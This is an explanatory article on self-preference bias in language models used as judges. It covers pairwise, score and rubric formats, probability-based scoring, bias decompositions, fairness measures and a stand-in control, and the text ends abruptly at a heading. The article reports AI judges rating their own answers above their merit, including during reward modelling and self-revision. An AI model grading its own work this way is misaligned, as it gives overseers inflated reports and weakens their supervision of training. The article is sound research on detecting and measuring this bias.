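# Self-preference bias when language models evaluate their own outputs

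## Language models as judges of text, their own included

Self-preference bias is a language model's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. Developers routinely use language models to grade answers, summaries and code, and the grader is often the model that wrote some of the material or a closely related one. Reports of this bias in chatbots began to appear in 2023. Researchers still disagree about what causes it and how large it is after accounting for the text's actual quality.

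*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) gives one example in which a user typed "Please list the blue items" with no other context. GPT-4 replied that, as a language model, it could not see the objects around the user, but it listed ten common blue things anyway and asked for more context. GPT-3.5-Turbo, its weaker predecessor, simply listed ten blue things. The human rater preferred the simple list, but GPT-4, when asked to compare the two answers, chose its own.

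Wataoka and colleagues picked this case at random from those where the human rater had favoured the other model's answer. They regard both answers as good, and the verdict depended on style. GPT-3.5-Turbo also chose its own answer, as the human had. Both models therefore showed self-preference, which means choosing one's own output over another's, whether or not it is better. Only GPT-4's choice may show self-preference *bias*, the part that quality does not justify, and the standard of quality here is one person's preference about lists.

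### What a judge does

A judge, in this literature, is a language model prompted to score, rank or check text. The main reason to use one is cost. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, noted that human ratings are slow and expensive, and that older automatic measures are of little use for open-ended questions because they compare a text with a reference answer, which such questions lack. They wrote 80 two-turn questions (MT-bench) and compared GPT-4's verdicts on the answers with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time on the first turn, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. This level of agreement made model judges respectable, but it does not rule out a bias towards one author, since even a judge that makes few errors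 may make them mostly in that author's favour.

Judges work in three main formats, which Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, set side by side:

- In pairwise comparison the judge reads a question with two answers and chooses the better one, or declares a tie.
- In direct assessment it reads one answer and gives it a score on a numerical scale.
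- In rubric-based evaluation it checks one answer against yes/no criteria that someone wrote beforehand, such as "no commas", and the share of criteria met can then serve as the score.

When models are compared in pairs, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so six models make 15 pairs and sixteen make 120. Scoring each answer separately avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss fine differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Yes/no criteria are narrower and easier to inspect, but many are needed. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Some of these criteria concern accuracy, while others concern matters such as tone, where answering yes or no is still a judgement call.

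Self-preference takes a different form in each evaluation format. A judge can choose its own answer from a pair, score its own answer higher than equally good work, or mark a criterion as met when its own answer fails it. Pombal and colleagues found all three, and the pairwise form was clearly the most severe.

### From a verdict to a number

A bare "A" or "B" gives the winner and nothing about the margin. Researchers recover the margin from the way a language model produces text. At each step the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, and the software picks one. If the prompt asks for "A" or "B", the probabilities of those two tokens can serve as a divided vote. Wataoka and colleagues use the formula

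score(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

where p(A) is the probability of the token "A" given everything in the prompt. Suppose a judge gives 0.60 to "A", 0.20 to "B", and the remaining 0.20 to other tokens, including the one for a tie. The score for A is then 0.75. The division throws away the leftover, which lets researchers compare judges that differ in how much probability they spread over other replies. In this set-up the judge writes an explanation first, and the researchers take the probabilities at the point where the letter of the verdict is due. They dropped replies that did not follow the required form.

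Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, likewise define a judge's preference as the probability that it votes for answer A, given the question and both answers. The judge's self-preference score is the average of this probability over many questions when A is its own answer. When researchers write that a model "prefers" a text, they usually mean only a number of this kind.

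Single ratings get a similar treatment. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had judges rate news summaries from one to five, multiplied each possible rating by its probability, and added up the results. A judge that puts 0.7 on "4" and 0.3 on "5" has given a rating of 4.3. To make such ratings comparable with pairwise votes, they divided the judge's rating of its own summary by the sum of its ratings for the two summaries. With 4.3 for its own and 3.9 for the other, the score is about 0.52. (On this conversion even a five against a one comes out at 0.83, so a score slightly above one half can stand for a visible difference in ratings.)

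Another problem is that pairwise verdicts depend on which answer comes first in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, to produce two similar answers, and then showed every pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored the first answer. Near-identical answers are a hard test, but order also mattered when the texts came from different sources. Panickssery and colleagues used summaries by different models and by people, and found that swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58%, and that of Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, in 89%.

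A judge that always picks the first answer would appear to prefer its own answers if the researcher always put them first. Researchers usually correct for this by running each pair in both orders, but they combine the two results differently. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise called a tie. Wataoka and colleagues, like Panickssery and colleagues, average the two scores, so a judge that gives its own answer 0.9 in first place and 0.4 in second averages 0.65. Averaging cancels a consistent bias towards one position, but an average near 0.5 may come from a judge that scores the answers equally or from one that responds almost only to position. Panickssery and colleagues therefore also reported results without the pairs where the judge's preference reversed with the order, which for Llama 2 leaves about one pair in nine.

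Those figures describe models from 2023, but Pombal and colleagues still tested every pair in both orders in 2026. They used a slightly looser rule, counting a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. Yes/no criteria avoid order effects because the judge sees only one answer.

### Where the judge is also the author

Leaderboards are the most visible case. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes that leaderboards such as AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to evaluate chatbots' answers, tend to favour long outputs and outputs that resemble the judge's own. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with baseline answers from a different version of GPT-4. If GPT-4 favours answers from related models, all unrelated models lose points. Their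 order relative to one another might not change, but a GPT-4 model would gain on them. Whatever bias was present did not ruin the ranking, since the benchmark's creators found that its results tracked human votes better than other common automatic benchmarks did.

On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored its own performance about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did, a small gap that could still change the ranking of leading models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that developers who know which model does the judging may gradually tune their systems to produce outputs it scores highly.

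Models also grade text during training. In reward modelling, a model's scores for candidate outputs steer the training of another model or of a later version of itself. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model criticises and ranks outputs according to written principles. Panickssery and colleagues worry that such a grader would give higher marks to models similar to itself, and so supervise them less strictly. Judge and author are closest in self-revision, where one model drafts a text, comments on the draft and rewrites it using those comments. If the model judges its own draft too favourably, that error could carry into the next round.

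"Self" is a loose term here. Panickssery and colleagues use it to mean the same underlying model given two different prompts, and they don't claim that the model has any notion of itself. In practice, the judge is often only from the same model family as the model that wrote the text, meaning that both come from one developer and share training data or ancestry.

### The first reports

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested for self-preference by comparing how often model judges and human judges preferred each of six models' answers. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than humans gave it, Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They called this "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, but did not conclude that the models had it, because the data were limited, the differences were small, and the judges also favoured some other models. They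 thought a controlled test would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

Koo and colleagues had models judge one another's answers to 50 questions, in every pairing and both orders. When aliases such as "System Star" replaced the models' names, GPT-4 preferred its own answers at a rate of 0.78 and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, at 0.58. Random choice would give 0.24, which suggests that a preference counted only if it held in both orders. When the prompt gave the real names, the rates dropped to 0.06 for GPT-4 and 0.17 for ChatGPT.

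Panickssery and colleagues later cited this study as finding less self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, contrary to their own results. That description fits only the runs with real names. In the anonymous runs, which used aliases, GPT-4 favoured itself more, as Zheng and colleagues also found. The named runs are also weak evidence of low self-preference in GPT-4, because it chose the first answer in both orders in 46% of the pairs and the last answer in both orders in another 33%. Position thus determined about four fifths of its verdicts, compared with less than a quarter in the anonymous runs, and left little room for any other preference. Wataoka and colleagues later checked eight judges against human votes and measured the largest bias in GPT-4 and a value fairly close to zero in GPT-3.5-Turbo.

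However, the 0.78 does not measure bias, because most of GPT-4's opponents in that experiment were much weaker models. Koo and colleagues themselves noted that a model that writes better answers will naturally choose its own more often.

A third 2023 report, *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023), scored summaries of news articles without asking models for verdicts. Each score was the sum of the log-probabilities that a model assigned to the summary's successive tokens, given the article or a human-written reference summary. Across 20 such evaluators, built on older models such as BART, T5, GPT-2 and GPT-3, scores tended to be highest when the evaluator and the writer were the same model. The effect was stronger without a reference summary, and stronger again when evaluator and writer matched in size and fine-tuning. Some of this effect is nearly built in, because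 a model generates text to which it assigns high probability, and the score measures that probability. GPT-4 was not among the models, so the study does not show whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 favoured itself more.

### Candidate explanations

Several explanations could account for GPT-4's verdict on the blue items, and more than one may be true. The simplest is that GPT-4's answer was better, whatever this rater thought. Roytburg and colleagues stress poor judgement on hard items, where a judge that cannot tell which answer is right may be no more likely to vote for its own weak answer than for another model's. Panickssery and colleagues proposed recognition, meaning that a judge can identify its own text and favours it for that reason. Wataoka and colleagues propose familiarity, meaning that judges give higher marks to any text with low perplexity (wording the judge finds probable), whoever wrote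 it. Shared mistakes would matter more in arithmetic than in lists of blue things, because a model that got a sum wrong when answering may get it wrong again when marking and pass its own error as correct. If the prompt carries an authorship label, which says who wrote the text, the judge may be responding to the label more than to the text. Motive is the most demanding explanation, because the judge would have to err in its own favour in order to serve some goal it has, as psychologists hold that people sometimes do.

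## When preferring one's own answer is deserved and when it is bias

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. That figure alone is not evidence of bias. The other judges also ranked Opus's answers first, so Opus may have been right to prefer them.

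A raw self-preference rate therefore depends on both the quality of the answers and how the judge treats them. In another part of the study, the models played the doctor in simulated consultations, and the judges ranked the transcripts at several lengths. After two turns, the judges together ranked Qwen 3.5 122B, an open model from Alibaba, first of the eight, and it preferred its own transcript in 72.6% of comparisons. After eight turns they ranked it last, and the same model preferred its own transcript in 29.9% of comparisons. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise attributes the raw gap between the scores judges gave their own work and the scores they gave others' work to the quality of the work and to two judges that gave inflated ratings.

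### Earned and unearned votes

To separate quality from favouritism, researchers need a reference verdict, an independent answer to which output is better. It can come from a test, an answer key, human raters or a panel of other models. Roytburg and colleagues use it to sort pairs of outputs into those where the judge's own answer is better and those where it is worse. A vote for its own answer is legitimate self-preference in the first group and illegitimate in the second. The legitimate and illegitimate rates are the average probabilities that the judge votes for its own answer in each group. Accuracy here means the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, so it describes the model as an author.

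The overall rate is a weighted average of these two rates:

self-preference = accuracy × legitimate rate + (1 − accuracy) × illegitimate rate

Bias is self-preference minus accuracy, because an ideal judge would choose its own answer exactly as often as that answer wins. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

bias = (1 − accuracy) × illegitimate rate − accuracy × (1 − legitimate rate)

Roytburg and colleagues call the first product unearned credit and the second unrecognised merit.

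Suppose the judge's answer is better in 120 of 200 pairs. The judge picks its own answer in 114 of those 120 and in 40 of the other 80, or 154 times in all, so self-preference is 0.77. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is better, is 0.60, so the bias is 0.17. The formula gives the same result. Unearned credit is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 (the 40 undeserved wins), unrecognised merit is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 (the 6 deserved wins the judge missed), and the difference is 0.17.

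Because the formula subtracts one kind of error from the other, a judge can have zero bias and still make many errors. If this judge had voted against its own answer in 40 of the 120 pairs where that answer deserved to win, its bias would be zero, but it would have been wrong in 80 of the 200 pairs. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on the illegitimate rate. But a coin toss would also produce the example's rate of 0.50, so they compare the rate with how often the judge votes for equally poor answers from other models.

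### The fairness measure and GPT-4

Wataoka and colleagues measure bias differently, using a test called Equal Opportunity from research on fair classifiers. In lending, a bank would pass the test if it approved the same share of creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. For a judge model, the answers that human raters preferred take the place of the creditworthy applicants, and the two groups are the judge's own answers and other models' answers. The measure is the share of the judge's human-preferred answers that it chooses, minus the same share for other models' answers. In the 200-pair example, the judge chose 114 of its own 120 human-preferred answers (0.95) and 40 of the other models' 80 (0.50), so the measure is 0.45.

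The human verdicts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. Users preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, and GPT-4 as judge chose the same answer in 1,852 of those (0.945). Users preferred the other model's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 chose the same answer in only 118 of those (0.425), a difference of 0.52.

The decomposition gives a very different figure for the same votes. GPT-4 took 160 wins that users had not given it and passed up 108 that they had. The net excess is 52 pairs out of 2,238, a bias of about 0.02. The two results differ because the decomposition weights each kind of error by how often it can occur, and GPT-4 had few chances to take an unearned win. The fairness measure gives the 278 losing pairs the same weight as the 1,960 winning ones. (When a judge's answers win exactly half the time, the decomposition always gives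 half the value of the fairness measure.)

A judge with no preference for its own text could also score high on the fairness measure, so we can't assume that the 0.52 is the real bias and the 0.02 an artefact of GPT-4's strength. Suppose a judge can tell which answer is better in 42.5% of pairs and, in the rest, picks the author that usually wins. It doesn't need to know the authors' names, since thoroughness or layout may point to the stronger one. When GPT-4 is in the pair, the usual winner is GPT-4. The table compares this judge with one that can identify the better answer equally often but chooses at random when unsure.

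| Judge | Accuracy | Legitimate rate | Illegitimate rate | Bias by decomposition | Fairness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 200-pair example | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Hypothetical: follows the usual winner when unsure | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Hypothetical: tosses a coin when unsure | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.29 | −0.22 | 0.00 |

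The judge that follows the usual winner agrees with the human raters in 93% of pairs, and the judge that tosses a coin agrees in 71%. Yet the fairness measure finds a large bias in the first judge and none in the second. The decomposition also has a problem, because it scores the coin-tossing judge as heavily biased against itself.

The results for the other judges fit this explanation fairly well. Three small, early open models (oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b) had negative values, meaning they undervalued their own answers. Their answers probably lost more often than they won, so a judge that favors the usual winner would tend to choose the other model's answer. GPT-4 could still have a real bias. A stronger test would show the same pairs to a third model of similar skill and check whether it also sided with GPT-4 in the 160 disputed cases.

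Mistakes by the human raters also raise the score. Suppose GPT-4's answers are truly better in 95% of pairs and each rater errs 10% of the time. The raters would then prefer the other answer in 14% of pairs and be wrong in about two thirds of those cases. A perfect judge would agree with them 99% of the time when they preferred GPT-4 and 32% of the time when they did not, and the difference gives a score of 0.67. The assumed error rate is plausible, because two such raters would agree 82% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues found 81% agreement among experts.

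### Tasks with an answer key

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids raters' mistakes by using tasks with answers that can be checked: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions testing factual knowledge (MMLU), and a set of programming tasks checked by running the code (MBPP+). The eleven judges came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and ranged in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair in both orders and gave their verdicts without reasoning first. To measure how often a judge was right, the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

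Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in code. These models also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 in all three areas. The researchers conclude that strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly legitimate. When Llama-3.3-70B preferred its own answer, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time in mathematics, 89% on factual questions and 81% in code. For Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, the figures were 52%, 33% and 53%.

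Their "legitimate self-preference ratio" is the share of the judge's votes for itself that were correct, which differs from the legitimate rate in the decomposition. In the 200-pair example, the ratio is 114 of 154, or 0.74, while the legitimate rate is 0.95. The ratio depends heavily on the opponents. A judge that always voted for itself would have a ratio of 0.60 in the example, and 0.97 against opponents that it beats 97% of the time.

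Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own answers was deserved less often when the opponent was stronger. When it preferred its own answer to that of Llama-3.2-1B, it was right 99% of the time in mathematics, 93% on factual questions and 98% in code. The figures against GPT-4o were 87%, 45% and 40%, so more than half of its votes for itself on factual questions and code were undeserved. The conclusion that strong models deserve their self-preference holds for a strong judge among mostly weaker opponents, but it may not hold between two leading models, where a small bias could decide the ranking.

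Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues also measured how often a judge chooses its own answer when that answer is wrong and its opponent's is right. Averaged over the seven opponents, Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of cases in mathematics, 73.5% on factual questions and 63% in code. Llama-3.2-3B did so in 33%, 30% and 44%. Across the eleven judges, this illegitimate self-preference rose with skill at the task, clearly in mathematics and factual questions and more weakly in code. The researchers consider this a safety problem because more capable models seem more confident in their answers even when those answers are wrong.

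The 86% average is unreliable, however, because it gives all seven opponents equal weight even though some contribute very few cases. Qwen2.5-72B seldom fails a mathematics problem that a weak model solves. Against Mistral-7B, it chose its own wrong answer 100% of the time, but the published figures imply at most four such problems. Against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the opponents that performed best, it did so about half the time.

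On factual questions the opponent made an even larger difference. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 21% of the time when the correct answer came from GPT-4o, and 100% of the time when it came from Llama-3.2-1B. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 11% and 90%. This range fits a judge that favors whichever model usually wins, since a fixed preference for its own text would not vary so much with the opponent. Another possible reason is that a tiny model sometimes picks the right option by luck and explains it badly. The judge may then be marking down the poor explanation, while the answer key records only that the option was correct.

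Answer keys establish only whether an answer is correct. When both answers are correct, or neither is, an answer key can't show which is better, so this method doesn't measure favouritism in style. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues expect their results to carry over to open-ended tasks, partly because many of those contain checkable parts, such as the factual claims in a persuasive essay. That seems reasonable for the factual claims, but it gives little guidance on whether a judge overrates its own way of arguing.

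### Other models as the reference

Open-ended requests have no answer key, but a panel of other models can be used instead. In *Beyond the Surface*, Zhi-Yuan Chen, Hao Wang and colleagues (2025) used a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and tested judges mainly from other families. They subtracted the win rate the panel gave a judge's answers from the win rate the judge gave its own answers. The difference is the bias term in the decomposition, self-preference minus accuracy, with the panel's verdicts treated as correct.

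In one of their comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama, judging the same pairs, gave Qwen 50.0%. Either model could be the biased one, so these two figures are not enough to tell which. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, which suggests that Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers and that Llama overvalued its own by 4.5 points.

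Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found that bias was smaller in larger models. They had Qwen2.5-Instruct models of several sizes compare their own answers to general requests with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The bias was 41.7 points for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. This seems to contradict the finding that stronger models are more likely to favour their own wrong answers.

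The decomposition removes most of the conflict. Suppose a strong judge's answers win 95% of pairs, with a legitimate rate of 0.98 and an illegitimate rate of 0.80. Its bias is 0.05 × 0.80 − 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.02. If a weak judge's answers win 10% of pairs and it votes at random, both rates are 0.50 and its bias is 0.90 × 0.50 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.40. The strong judge prefers its own losing answers more often than the weak judge does, but it has few of them. The weak judge's 40 points come entirely from random voting, and the smallest Qwen model's 41.7 points could have the same cause.

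Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues checked the panel by having people compare two Llama models' answers to 100 requests. The larger model's win rate was 66% according to the panel and 63% according to the human annotators, but panel and annotators agreed on only 74 of the individual pairs. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel in a win rate, so the panel may be good enough for estimating an overall bias. However, the remaining gap of 3 points is larger than the 2.1 points measured for the 14-billion-parameter model, and a sample of 100 is too small to settle such differences. The panel also cannot reliably identify which particular votes were illegitimate, because people would disagree with it on about a quarter of them.

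For each medical answer, Ansari and colleagues take the average rank given by the seven other competing models and subtract the rank given by the model that wrote it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so writing better answers does not by itself raise a model's measured self-preference. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places in a list of eight. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

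GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of bias. It preferred its own answer in 89.5% of comparisons, which amounts to an average rank of about 1.7, while outside judges ranked the same answers at about 4.7. A ranking leaves little room for bias to show when a model's answers are already near the top. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers only 0.97 places higher than the outside judges did, but that was nearly the largest difference possible, because those judges already ranked them at about 2.0 on average.

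Scores gave a different order from ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the outside judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answer a low score and every other answer a lower one. Ranks remove the effect of strictness, but they still measure only how far one model departs from other models. If all eight favour long answers, that shared preference cancels out. A model that favours a quality the others overlook, and writes answers with that quality, will appear to favour itself even if doctors would agree with its judgements. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review when they published, so they could not tell which judges were closer to clinical opinion.

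Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to control for quality by pairing answers that are about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 models to 100 everyday requests on a ten-point scale. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones, and the researchers recorded how often it chose its own both when it was shown first and when it was shown second. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the same judge chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

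Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.23. Eight models had a positive bias, nine had a negative one, and three were close to zero. If these figures are right, self-preference bias is far from universal among recent models, and about as many models disfavour their own answers as favour them.

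However, Yang and colleagues rely on two model judges to establish that the answers are equal in quality. The judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Three human experts who grouped difficult cases by quality agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs, so some answers treated as equal probably do differ in quality.

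The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues claim when they present it as a correction for general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. It covers every pair of outside answers, with each answer designated in turn. Whenever the judge picks the same answer in both orders, exactly one of the two designations counts as a success, so the expected baseline is half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever the judge's taste. It therefore corrects for judges whose choices change with the order of the answers, but not for a judge that likes long answers and also writes them.

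### Human scores and differences of taste

Human ratings are the natural reference where the purpose of the judge is to replace human raters. Using them takes some care, because a model may simply be a more generous marker than a person. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, handle this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score. In simplified form, their model is

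judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-bias (if the answer is the judge's own) + family bias (if it comes from a relative) + error

Leniency is the judge's general generosity, so a judge that is equally generous to every model, including itself, has high leniency but no self-bias. Sensitivity is how closely the judge's scores follow human scores. A further term allows for differences between the qualities being scored, such as helpfulness and conciseness. In one simulated example, leniency is zero, sensitivity is 0.8 and self-bias is 0.25. If humans score two answers at 0.5, the judge gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

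The data covered 596 prompts and nine models released up to 2024. Three trained annotators scored every answer on six qualities, and the nine models scored the same answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored their own answers higher than the human scores warranted. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B showed negative self-bias, mostly because it scored its own answers too low on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models of their own family, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but most scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0 on a common scale, and the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the size of the self-bias.

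Estimates of such small effects depend on how precise the human scores are. The annotators' agreement averaged 0.28 on a standard index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that this index runs low when most scores are the same, and all three annotators agreed in 81% of cases. Noise in the human scores weakens their estimated link with the judge's scores, so the regression counts some of the real difference in quality as self-bias. If a fair judge's own answers were better by 0.04 and noise halved the estimated link, the regression would show a self-bias of 0.02 where none exists. As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with the average scores of models outside the judge's family. The pattern stayed much the same, so the results don't depend on these particular annotators.

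On matters of taste, even perfectly precise human scores can establish only that a judge rates its own answers higher than people do, not that it does so because the answers are its own. The training that leads a model to write in a certain way may also lead it, as a judge, to value that way of writing in anyone's work. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the judge and annotators share the same systematic preferences, self-bias aside. When they tested this assumption for length, their estimates of self-bias hardly changed, but they did not test it for style.

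## Bias or poor judgement on hard questions

Researchers can use a reference verdict to identify the votes a judge gave to its own losing answers, but the verdict doesn't explain why the judge cast them. Roytburg and colleagues object to counting all these votes as bias. The illegitimate rate covers only questions on which the judge's own answer lost, and a model that cannot answer a question well may also be bad at judging other answers to it.

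A model that fails a geometry problem because it never learned the relevant theorem may have to guess when it later compares its own wrong proof with a correct one. If it guesses, it will pick its own proof about half the time, so its illegitimate rate will be about 50% even though authorship played no part. Roytburg and colleagues compare such a judge to a student who cannot solve a problem unaided and then meets it again as a multiple-choice question.

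Earlier studies with reference verdicts did not adjust their bias figures for how well the judge could evaluate hard questions. A high rate of illegitimate self-preference could therefore come from favouritism, poor judgement, or both.

### The stand-in control

Roytburg and colleagues separate the two by asking the same judge about the same question again, with its own answer swapped for someone else's. The procedure has four steps:

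1. Take a question on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's answer, according to the reference verdict.
2. Find other models whose answers to that question also lost to the same opponent's answer. These are the stand-in answers.
3. Show the judge each stand-in answer beside the opponent's, in both orders, and record the probability that it votes for the stand-in.
4. Subtract the average of these probabilities from the probability that the judge voted for its own answer.

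For a question x this gives

excess(x) = s(x, own answer, opponent) − s(x, stand-in, opponent)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. If a judge gives its own losing answer 0.70 and gives two stand-ins 0.60 and 0.50, the excess on that question is 0.15. The researchers average the excess over all the questions the judge lost and use a paired t-test to check whether the average is reliably above zero. A question that is hard to judge is hard in both rounds, so its difficulty should largely cancel out.

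In the earlier example of 200 pairs, the judge's answer lost in 80, and the judge voted for it in 40 of those, or 50%. Suppose the judge also votes for stand-ins in 36 of the 80, or 45%. The excess is then 5 percentage points, or four votes. The other 36 votes are still mistakes, and a developer who relies on this judge should worry about them, but the judge makes just as many in favor of other models. In the decomposition of bias, unearned credit was 0.20 of all pairs. Under this control, authorship accounts for only 0.02 of that 0.20.

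### How much of the bias remained

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 37,448 pairs across 16 models and nine datasets. They reran four earlier studies: Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues' tasks with answer keys, Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues' open-ended tasks with a panel of models, Panickssery and colleagues' news summaries, and a reading-comprehension experiment by Mahbub and Feng. Most of the judges were open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma 2 families.

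They conclude that about 10% of the measured bias exceeds the control. Their exact figure, 10.4%, matches a simple average over 50 of the 54 judge-dataset combinations in their results, apparently leaving out the four that involve news summaries. Including those four would lower the share to 6.5%.

Negative and positive results offset each other in this average. In 21 of the 54 combinations, the judge voted for its own losing answer no more often than for the stand-ins. In 28, it voted for its own significantly more often, by about 10 points on average and 23 at most. In the other five, it voted for its own more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test therefore detected a moderate bias in about half of the combinations.

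The table gives some of the results. The stand-in rate is the judge's rate for its own answers minus the published excess. MMLU is the set of factual questions, AlpacaEval is a set of general requests, and XSUM is a set of news articles to summarise.

| Judge and dataset | Votes for own losing answer | Votes for stand-ins | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
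| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The two Qwen judges on AlpacaEval illustrate the objection most clearly. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues measured a large bias in the smallest Qwen model, but the control suggests that the model was voting at random. It voted for its own losing answers about half the time, and for stand-ins at the same rate.

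Larger Qwen models voted for their own losing answers less often but had a larger excess. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the illegitimate rate fell from 49.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 35.8% at 7 billion and 22.3% at 32 billion, while the excess rose from zero to 3.3 and then 11.9 points. Ranking these judges by their raw rates would therefore have put them in roughly the wrong order. Similarly, on code, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lower raw rates of the eleven judges (25.8%) but the largest excess (10.3 points).

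On factual questions, the excess also grew with model size, from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues' finding that more capable models more often favour their own wrong answers therefore still holds for these questions after the control, although the effect for the largest Qwen model is about a third of its original size. The evidence is weaker in mathematics, where only two of eleven judges still had a significant excess, and Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point excess is based on just 20 problems.

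The control also helps explain why Qwen2.5-72B's illegitimate rate depended so much on the opponent. In the re-run on factual questions, the judge chose its own wrong answer 99.6% of the time against the tiny Llama-3.2-1B and 30.9% against GPT-4o. But it also chose stand-ins 87% of the time against Llama and 19% against GPT-4o, so the excess was about 12 points in both cases. Most of the difference came from how the judge treated the opponent's answer. But the excess varied across the other five opponents, from 9.5 to 33.6 points.

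### Choosing fair stand-ins

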